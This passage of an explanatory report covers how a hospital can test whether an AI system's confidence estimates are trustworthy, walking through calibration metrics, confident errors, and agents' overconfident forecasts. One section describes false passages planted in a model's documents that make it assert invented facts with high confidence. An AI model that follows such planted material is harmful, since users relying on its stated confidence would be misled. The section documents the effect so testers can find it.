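Suppose a hospital has chosen one of these methods, and its system now prints "95%" next to a recommended dose. Before anyone relies on that number, the hospital needs to know whether about 95% of the answers marked "95%" are correct, and whether answers with lower numbers are wrong more often. It can test this without knowing how the software produces the number, by having people mark a sample of answers as right or wrong and comparing their marks with the estimates.

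### Collecting and marking the answers

The test questions should come from the system's intended use. The hospital could run the system on doctors' real questions for a few weeks without showing anyone the answers, and then take a random sample. Questions from a textbook or a public benchmark may have been in the model's training data, though they are easier to get. The sample should keep the awkward questions, including any about drugs that don't exist. It must not include any questions whose marked answers the hospital used to build the estimate.

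The test applies to a whole configuration, including the model version, the instructions and any documents the system searches. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, a safety mechanism passed about 8% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so the published scores reflect both models.

Next, the hospital has to decide what counts as correct. An answer might give a dose within 5% of the right one, or the right dose without a vital warning. The hospital can mark a long answer as a whole or split it into factual claims, as Hu and colleagues suggest. The choice matters because a letter with 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, has only a 67% chance of being free of errors.

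The hospital should write these rules down before it sees any results. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their plan in advance and later listed where they had departed from it. They left out responses that their software couldn't read, along with 54 in which a model hedged with words like "maybe". To compare the models on equal terms, they kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test. A hospital can't discard questions this way, because a doctor who gets a garbled reply still needs an answer. It should decide beforehand whether to count such replies as errors or abstentions.

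At least two qualified people should mark each answer independently, without seeing its confidence estimate, since a marker who sees "95%" may check less carefully. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pharmacists agree on 90% of the answers, and each marks 73.5% of all the answers correct. If they had marked at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.735² + 0.265², or 61%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If kappa is low, the definition of "correct" probably needs more work.

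Marking errors also limit how high a confidence the hospital can test. Suppose 99% of the answers with 99% confidence are correct, but the pharmacists mismark a random 5% of all answers. They will mark only about 94% of those high-confidence answers as correct, so an accurate estimate will look overconfident.

### Scoring the estimate

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 marked answers, and its system gives only four levels of confidence.

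| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | +10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | +5 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 |
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 50% | −10 points |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average size of the gap in the last column, weighted by the number of answers:

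ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the groups. For the hospital, this gives 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.065.

That seemingly respectable result obscures the most important number, the error rate among answers released without review. If the hospital releases answers with at least 90% confidence, it releases the first group, for a coverage of 40%. Of these 400 answers, 60 (15%) are wrong, whereas 95% confidence implied 20 (5%). Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, because the margin of error for a group this size is only about 3.5 points.

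A 90% threshold makes sense when an error costs ten times as much as a review. Releasing an answer with a 15% chance of being wrong then costs, on average, 1.5 times as much as reviewing it, so the hospital would do better to ignore the estimate and review everything.

ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. Most confidence estimates take many values, so the tester has to sort them into ranges. Michael and colleagues used ten equal ranges and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. If the hospital put all 1,000 answers into a single range, average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 73.5%. ECE would fall to 0.045, because the underconfidence in the last group would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

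Small samples raise ECE because chance alone produces some gaps between confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 answers divided like these. With only 100 answers, the average would be about 0.06, so an ECE of 0.065 would not be a sign of a problem.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between each confidence estimate and the result, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

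Brier score = (1/N) Σ (confidence − result)²

A lower score is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 40% adds only 0.16. The hospital's score is 0.186. For comparison, it would score 0.195 if it gave every answer a confidence of 73.5%, the system's overall accuracy. By this measure, the confidence estimate improves on that baseline by less than 5%.

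AUROC measures discrimination. With half a point for ties, it is

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(both have the same confidence)

for a randomly chosen pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. The hospital has 735 right answers and 265 wrong ones, which make 194,775 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 104,950 of them, and the two tie in 49,375. AUROC is therefore (104,950 + 24,687.5)/194,775, or 0.67.

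### Calibration without discrimination

The hospital can fix the calibration quite easily by relabelling 95% as 85%, 80% as 75% and 40% as 50%, to match the results. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) describes this and other methods for turning raw scores into meaningful confidence, all of which need a held-out set. Relabelling automatically makes ECE zero on the answers used to choose the new labels, so the hospital needs fresh answers to test whether the improvement is real.

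AUROC is still 0.67, because relabelling hasn't changed the order of the answers. No answer now has a confidence above 85%, so the system releases nothing at a 90% threshold. That is the right result for this estimate, and safer than before, but the hospital again has to review all 1,000 answers.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes an extreme case, similar to the forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day. A model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold releases either every answer or none. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can produce such an estimate, so a supplier that advertises only a low ECE hasn't shown that its estimate is useful.

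Poor discrimination is much harder to repair, because relabelling the scores cannot separate a right answer from a wrong answer that has the same score. The system has to release both or withhold both.

### What a lower error rate costs

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to work out how many correct answers a system loses in this way. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong. They modelled the confidence values on published results, so right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but with a lot of overlap. They then adjusted the values until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining difficulty would come from poor discrimination.

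In the simulation, the confidence estimate had an AUROC of 0.71, and the system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut errors from 25% to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The loss became negligible, at under 5%, only when the AUROC was about 0.95 or higher.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstained. The error rate was higher among the questions it answered. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

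| AUROC | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 5% | 6–7% |

A doctor who receives an answer cares about the figure in the last column. Reducing it to 5% would require the system to withhold far more of its correct answers, about 97% with the confidence distributions that Yona and colleagues used for their main simulation.

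These losses depend on the shape of the overlap as well as on AUROC. Suppose an estimate gives top confidence to 42% of the right answers and to none of the wrong ones, and ranks the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC is also 0.71 (0.42 plus half of 0.58). But a system using it could keep errors to 5% of the answers it gives while withholding about 54% of the correct answers, instead of 97%. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how many correct answers the system gives at every possible error rate, rather than relying on AUROC or ECE alone.

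For the hospital's original estimate, the whole curve fits in a small table.

| Release answers at or above | Coverage | Wrong among released answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 15% | 54% |
| 80% | 70% | 19% | 23% |
| 60% | 90% | 24% | 7% |
| 40% | 100% | 26.5% | 0% |

No threshold brings the error rate below 15%, so a hospital that needs 5% can reject the estimate without calculating anything else.

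Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, well below 0.95. In one study of medical questions, the best result for GPT-4 was 0.79. The small Qwen model that Xie and colleagues trained to judge its own answers averaged 0.879, but that was on the kinds of task it had trained on. Yona and colleagues suspect that models lack the information to separate all their errors from their knowledge, and they would rather have models express doubt than abstain. They acknowledge that their explanation is a conjecture, and other researchers think the information is there and that better methods will extract it.

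An estimate with an AUROC well below 0.95 can still be useful if someone reviews the answers the system withholds. The tax company's estimate, which flagged 160 of 200 errors, has an AUROC of about 0.81. At $500 per error, it saved $20,000 because a reviewer checked the flagged answers and customers still received the correct ones. The losses in the simulation are most serious when nobody is available to review the withheld answers.

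### How well models state their confidence

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely between sets. Most models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

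It is hard to tell whether difficulty causes this pattern when the questions also differ in other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, a test in which the difficulty varies but the task stays the same. The researchers give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the actual probability, so the researchers can score each confidence estimate against it.

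On average, the models stated 34.2% confidence that a guess was within one year of the correct answer, when the actual probability was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose when the target was easier, but by less than the actual probability did. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, which they call the hard-easy effect.

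A few of the results show how little accuracy reveals about calibration.

| Model | Average chance that the guess was right | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

All four models guessed about equally well, and the best possible score was only 56.8%. But Claude Haiku 3 was nearly 27 points too confident, and its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. The five models marketed as reasoning models were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. This is encouraging, since most leading models now reason before they answer. However, guessing ages at death is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

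The other six models also gave round numbers, with 91.4% of their estimates a multiple of 5%. Round estimates are awkward to use with a high threshold. If a hospital requires 99% confidence, the only multiple of 5% that qualifies is 100%.

The hard-easy effect can make tests on easy questions misleading. A confidence estimate that looks modest on textbook cases may be far too high on difficult ones, which are the cases doctors most want help with.

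### How often models admit that they don't know

A model can also show that it recognises the limits of its knowledge by declining to answer. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models the names of 200 bacteria that do not exist. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field". Others combined a real genus with an invented species, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*. The researchers told the models to rate how much they knew about each species and to reply "NA" if the name wasn't real.

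Overall, 33.6% of the replies indicated some knowledge of an invented species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. Replies of "limited" knowledge counted as hallucinations, though they are a milder error than inventing what the bacterium eats. The wording of the instructions also affected the rate. One Llama model hallucinated on 98% of the names with the shortest instructions and 74% with the longest.

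GPT-5-nano came first of 57 on this test, yet on the benchmark reported by The Decoder it had a hallucination rate of 85.1%, worse than the full GPT-5. The two tests pose different tasks and count errors differently, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show that applying a score from one use to another is risky. Caution explains part of its first place. When Münch and colleagues asked about real bacteria, GPT-5-nano replied "NA" about twice as often as other models.

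The models in both studies are now old. For the newest ones, the best public evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Few models scored above zero at its launch a year ago, but by this autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still scored 67 on the new version, and its results imply that about 13% of its definite answers are wrong.

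Much of this progress comes from greater knowledge, and less of it from better judgement about when to abstain. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. It therefore answered about 24% of all the questions wrongly, up from 22%, so the two changes cancelled out in the score. Anthropic's system card, a document that describes a model's testing, reports the same change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The two findings are consistent, because Fable and Mythos are versions of one underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

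Fable 5.2 seems to have improved on both counts. It answered 79% of the new questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 57% of the rest.

Google's Gemini 4 is at the other extreme, with a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct) of only 4% in two of its versions. This rate doesn't measure how far a user can trust the model's answers. If a model with a 4% rate gets half of the questions right, about 4% of its definite answers are wrong. If it gets only a tenth right, about 26% are wrong. Gemini 4's net score is no higher than 64, so it can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly and must have given no full answer to at least about a third of them.

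Developers' own reports are often less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a single hallucination test, on cases that users had flagged. Users can flag only the errors they notice, and hallucinations are most dangerous when nobody notices them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't judge how precise the measured error rate is. An error rate of 5% on 100 items, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

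Each Artificial Analysis score shows how one model balances right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at the level of caution its developer chose. The scores don't measure calibration or AUROC, so two models with different scores might have equally good discrimination and differ only in when they abstain. Hu and colleagues want benchmark reports to include calibration as standard. That would help, but the simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that reporting the full curve would help more.

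### From published scores to a particular use

Even a complete set of published scores would measure the system on questions other than the hospital's own, and the choice of questions can greatly change a score. Suppose a supplier adds 500 questions about invented drugs to the hospital's 1,000, and the system answers all 500 wrongly, with only 10% confidence. AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.88, because every right answer now outranks 500 more wrong ones. The system is no better for doctors who ask about real drugs, and 15% of the answers released at a 90% threshold are still wrong.

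The best model also depends on the subject. On an earlier version of its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* found that the leading models in the six subject areas came from three laboratories, and it advises choosing a model for the intended use instead of by its general performance. The published scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist.

Differences within one hospital can be just as large. Of the 400 answers at 95% confidence, suppose that 300 concerned adults and 285 of those were right, while 100 concerned children and only 55 were right. The total is 340, as before, but the estimate is calibrated for adults and dangerously high for children. The hospital will discover this only if it scores the two groups separately.

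Separate scoring takes a lot of marking. The hospital needs to find no errors in 299 released answers to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 released answers are wrong. If the system releases 40% of its answers, that takes about 750 questions. If a quarter of the released answers concern children, showing the same for those answers takes about 3,000 questions. Two pharmacists who each spent five minutes on every answer would need about 500 hours in total.

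## Errors that confidence estimates miss

The hospital's system printed "95%" next to doses for children, but only 55 of those 100 answers were right. The hospital would have been better off without the number, because a doctor who didn't see it might have looked the dose up. People use confidence estimates to decide which answers to check, so an error that an estimate misses may get less scrutiny than it would have with no estimate.

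How much harm the missed errors do depends on what the estimate replaces. The tax company's estimate missed 40 of its model's 200 errors. That is much better than releasing every answer unread, but a company that used to read every answer would now send out 40 more wrong ones. The estimate tends to miss errors for particular reasons, so those 40 are not spread randomly across the customers. The model may give a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, the questions may differ from those in the test, the prompt may contain something false, or the task may be so long that small risks add up.

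### Confident errors

A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it with high confidence. More surprisingly, models also give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model got right on every one of several attempts, then asked them again after an irrelevant introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were high in certainty, whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, or semantic entropy.

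One of the introductions contained deliberate spelling mistakes and encouraged guessing, so a sceptic could blame the prompt. A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 more natural prompts that human raters judged neutral. It counted a model as knowing an answer only if the model got the question right in all six attempts, five of which involved some randomness. Even a request for accuracy could make a model get such a question wrong. A Llama model named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulous answers.

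To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted their internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, without supplying any facts. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had got right six times out of six, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never got right. Although most errors of both kinds remained, the difference supports separating errors a model makes despite knowing the answer from those it makes because it doesn't know.

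Errors that a model made despite knowing the answer were uncommon in HACK, and 9% to 43% of them were high in certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. On one set of questions, a Mistral model under neutral prompts got about 9% of the answers it knew wrong, and about 40% of those errors were high in certainty, which implies a confident error on roughly 4% of the questions it could answer. "High" meant above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and in one case in the first study that cutoff was a probability of only 50%. A hospital with a 95% threshold would have stopped many of these high-certainty errors.

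Measuring confidence before deployment would not have stopped every hallucination, particularly in a model that has been through post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on about 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 95%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

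| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or more, before | After | Share wrong among all answers at 95% or more, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The paper stresses that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the models gave high probabilities to many more answers, including right ones. For somebody relying on a 95% threshold, the last two columns matter more, and they show a three- to tenfold increase. Before post-training, fewer than 5% of the answers above the threshold were wrong, as one would expect, but afterwards between a tenth and a quarter were.

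Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors to training a model to prefer one answer to another. This training widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, and the usual formula doesn't limit the gap, even when the model has no knowledge to support its choice. Asking again doesn't help much. When they took ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68% of the errors came back as the same invented name. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it, close to chance. However, they describe taking repeated answers only for the confident errors, so the 0.51 may not apply to a model's answers in general.

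Five defences that require no retraining, such as adding a warning to the prompt or asking the model to correct itself, could remove at most about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Limiting the probability gap during training worked better, cutting confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with standard training.

These were all small models, and there is less evidence about large ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a test of three Claude models, each of which answered 48 difficult science questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, agreed with itself 94% of the time on average, but its most common answer was right for only 58% of the questions. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%, but that is only about two more questions, too few to show which model is more accurate. The gap between Opus 4.7's agreement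 and its accuracy is much too large to attribute to chance.

### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the mainstream methods for estimating a model's uncertainty are all forms of clustering, which means sorting items into groups by similarity without knowing which group is right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly by grouping answers with the same meaning, while methods that score how similar the answers are do it less directly. Both measure how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer is rated as highly confident.

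The critique is convincing for methods that compare repeated answers. It is weaker for the method of asking a model whether its answer is true, which the paper also classifies as clustering. The main evidence for this classification is a plot in which the model's activations for high-scoring answers lie close together, separate from those for low-scoring answers, but a method whose scores matched the truth perfectly could produce the same plot.

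Chen and colleagues also found that, on one set of science questions, the methods flagged largely different questions as doubtful. Suppose each method picks the 100 most doubtful of 1,000 questions. Two random selections would share about ten. At the measured overlap, semantic entropy and the true-or-false method would share about 15, and the most similar pair of methods about 37. If each method picked 300, semantic entropy and the true-or-false method would share about 112, compared with 90 by chance. A hospital's choice of method would therefore largely determine which patients' answers were reviewed.

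Such low overlap can occur even when one method is good, if the others are poor. It may also be useful, because methods that miss different errors can catch more together than any of them does alone. This is a reason to train a classifier on several scores at once, as Mbacke and colleagues did.

One defence of confidence estimates is that some are tied to truth because they are trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues exempt these methods from the critique and want researchers to concentrate on them. In HACK, methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors, while classifiers trained on activations did almost equally well on both. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared the two approaches on three models and three sets of questions. The best trained classifier had a higher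 AUROC than the best untrained score in eight of the nine combinations, though the lead was sometimes only about 0.01.

The second reply is that an imperfect signal still lowers risk. Huang and colleagues present their figures as a warning, but the figures support this reply. After post-training, Mistral-7B answered 58% of all questions wrongly, but only 25% of those on which its confidence was at least 95%. These confident answers are still wrong too often to trust, but they are much less likely to be wrong than the rest.

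A better confidence signal could also save reviewers' time. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Reaching 76% required a clinician to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. But these numbers don't show that either system's signal was good. If reviewers never erred, checking a random 12% or 13% of the answers would have been enough to reach 76% on average. Reviewers' mistakes and the margin needed for statistical proof may explain why the systems needed more review than that.

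Chen and colleagues argue that a good average is not reassuring, because easy cases dominate it and it hides the dangerous errors. They propose a stricter test that counts how many errors the confidence estimate catches while flagging fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct answers. To be caught, an error must have lower confidence than almost every correct answer. A hospital can usually tolerate far more false alarms, so it will learn more from measuring the error rate among the answers it releases and closely reading the errors that got through.

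Testers can add reworded questions to such a test with little extra work. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that some rewording corrects from errors that persist under every rewording. The Arctic fox error belongs to the first group, so a tester who tried several prompts would find it. Testers cannot tell errors in the second group from knowledge by looking at the model's responses alone, so they need a marked answer or another source to find them.

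That source can be a second model, because models often fail on different questions. When HACK compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that disagreement within a small group of similar-sized models reliably identifies confident errors. A variant in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the probability that the second model assigns to the first one's answer. In its example, the first model confidently gives the wrong year, 1942, and the second assigns it a low probability. Still, different models often choose the same wrong answer, as *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out, and two models that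 learned the same misconception will both repeat it.

### Questions unlike the training questions

Training a confidence estimate on answers marked right or wrong ties it to whether answers are correct, but perhaps only for questions that resemble those used in training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on topics not used in training.

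The researchers compared each prediction with two quantities. One was accuracy, meaning the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 88%. An estimate that follows accuracy would lead the user to doubt this answer, while one that follows consistency would lead the user to trust it.

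After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models simply stated their confidence. For one Qwen model, however, confidence tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic (0.99 versus 0.84), but tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on medical questions (0.94 versus 0.81). The model often chose the same wrong option repeatedly on the medical questions, and on many of those its confidence was far too high.

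Yax and colleagues suspected that this was due less to medicine itself than to distance from the training questions. Their arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder training problems, while medical test topics such as ophthalmology were new. So they tested every model on every subject. The models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The researchers then measured the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the estimate came to mere consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

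A likely explanation is that the models learned to estimate their confidence both from where they tend to make mistakes on familiar topics and from how concentrated their own probabilities are. Only the second signal is available on a new topic, and a model can give a false answer as high a probability as a true one. The models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

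This weakens the first reply to Chen and colleagues. An estimate trained on marked answers becomes the kind of consistency measure they criticise when the questions are far from those it was trained on. It is still usually better than nothing, because consistency carries over to new subjects, but it no longer protects against confident errors.

An ordinary test can easily miss the problem. If a hospital divides its marked questions at random into a training set and a test set, almost every test question will closely resemble one in the training set, and the estimate will look excellent. The hospital should hold back all of one department's questions, as the researchers held back whole topics. If the estimate does much worse on them, the hospital should mark some of that department's answers and train on them before anyone relies on the estimate. The software could also measure how far each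 new question is from the marked ones, and show no confidence estimate when it is too far.

### False material in the prompt

Many products give the model documents to work from, which usually makes its answers more accurate. A false document can make them less accurate, and the confidence estimate may not reveal this. Zhou and colleagues asked three models the same questions with no background passage, with an accurate one, and with one that another model had rewritten to include plausible errors. Each model answered each question 15 times in each condition.

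With the false passages, the models often got a question wrong nearly every time. On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly wrong with a false one, measured uncertainty was low in all three models, even though the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. It also varied less from answer to answer than without the passage. The effect was strongest in Gemma3-12B. In the paper's opening example, a Qwen model is given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 US presidential election. It then names him as president with a higher score than it gave to "Joe Biden" without a passage.

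The researchers measured the most confident parts of each answer, so other parts may have been less certain. The result still makes sense, because a product that searches documents is supposed to follow them. A high probability may correctly indicate that a passage supports the answer even if the passage is false. If an old guideline in a hospital's files gives the wrong dose, the system may report that dose with 99% confidence because it has read the guideline correctly.

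Trained classifiers might help here, but the comparison in which they won eight times out of nine did not use the false passages. A tester can find out by planting errors in a sample of documents, as the main experiment did, and recording the confidence of the answers. Comparing the answers with and without the document would also expose a conflict, but it would raise many false alarms because good documents change answers too. The most direct protection is to control what goes into the files and to remove guidelines when they expire. People can also manipulate confidence scores deliberately.

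### Long answers and agents

A long answer can fail in many places, and so can an agent, a system in which a language model takes many actions in sequence. If an agent takes 50 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 98% per step, it is only 36%. An error of one percentage point in the estimate for each step would be hard to notice in a test of single answers, but it greatly changes the estimate for the whole task. For a 95% chance of getting all 50 steps right, each step needs to be about 99.9% reliable.

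Multiplying can also give the wrong result because real steps are rarely independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence estimate of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails, so even perfect estimates for the steps don't determine the task's chance of success.

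The same paper reports two experiments with real agents. In one, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered 300 questions by looking up articles in at most six steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later answered the same questions. In the other, two smaller models carried out household tasks in a simulated home in at most 50 steps. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the probability that the whole task would succeed. The household simulator includes a planner that calculates the agent's distance from its goal, so the researchers could mark a step as wrong if it increased that distance.

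For the Qwen agent in the simulated home, multiplying the average success rates of 50 steps, which assumes the steps are independent, gave a 13.9% chance of no wrong step. The actual figure was 27.4%, because errors tended to occur together in the same runs.

The agents' own forecasts were overconfident, which is a more dangerous fault. The table shows the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

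| Agent | Task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Looking up answers | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Looking up answers | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household tasks | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Household tasks | +30 points | +83 points |

All four agents became more overconfident as a run went on, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. In the household tasks, successful runs tended to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit would fail, but the agents' forecasts of success did not fall to match. Their confidence in individual steps, by contrast, was too low throughout the household runs. A company that tested only one of these estimates would have learned nothing about the other.

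A single average hides this. For the larger Qwen agent, underconfidence in early steps partly cancelled overconfidence in late steps, and the overall calibration error was 0.125. Adjusting the forecasts to match past results reduced that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Testers therefore need to report the size of the gap separately for early and late steps, and whether it reflects overconfidence or underconfidence.

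They also need a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. On household tasks, a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755 for the Qwen agent and 0.768 for the Llama agent. The agents' stated forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293. Chance is 0.5, so reversing the Llama agent's forecasts would have worked better than trusting them. But when Gemini looked up answers, its forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count did, although they were much too high. Because the result varies, a company has to make this comparison on its own tasks.

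Other methods look more promising than a forecast alone. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) took methods designed for single answers and tested them on five models and four sets of tasks that required tools. Running the whole task several times and comparing the runs was often the best method, but it takes a lot of computation and is only safe where the agent can practise without sending real emails or moving real money. Among the methods that need less computation, asking the model to assess its completed run was usually the best. Progress may be slow because, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), few benchmarks grade an agent's individual turns.

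Long reports are easier to handle than agents, because nothing irreversible happens while the model writes. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting the text into individual claims and checking each one against an outside source, such as a database, a search engine or, for a logical step, a proof checker. This also avoids relying on one language model to check another, but it doesn't catch omissions.

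With an agent, a warning's timing matters as much as its accuracy. In the household runs that went wrong, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, the agents' average confidence in their action was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, by the planner's measure of distance to the goal. But only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. The agents had used too many of their steps recovering, so a low forecast at step 45 would have been accurate but too late to save the task.

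## Setting the rule for answering, abstaining and referring to a person

A hospital that has tested its confidence estimate still has to decide when the software should show an answer to a doctor, withhold it, or send it to a pharmacist to check. It can choose a confidence threshold for showing answers unreviewed by weighing the harm from errors against the work of reviewing, but only if the estimate is well calibrated near that threshold. So the hospital should measure the error rate there directly and find out what doctors and pharmacists do with the answers they get.

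### Coverage and selective risk

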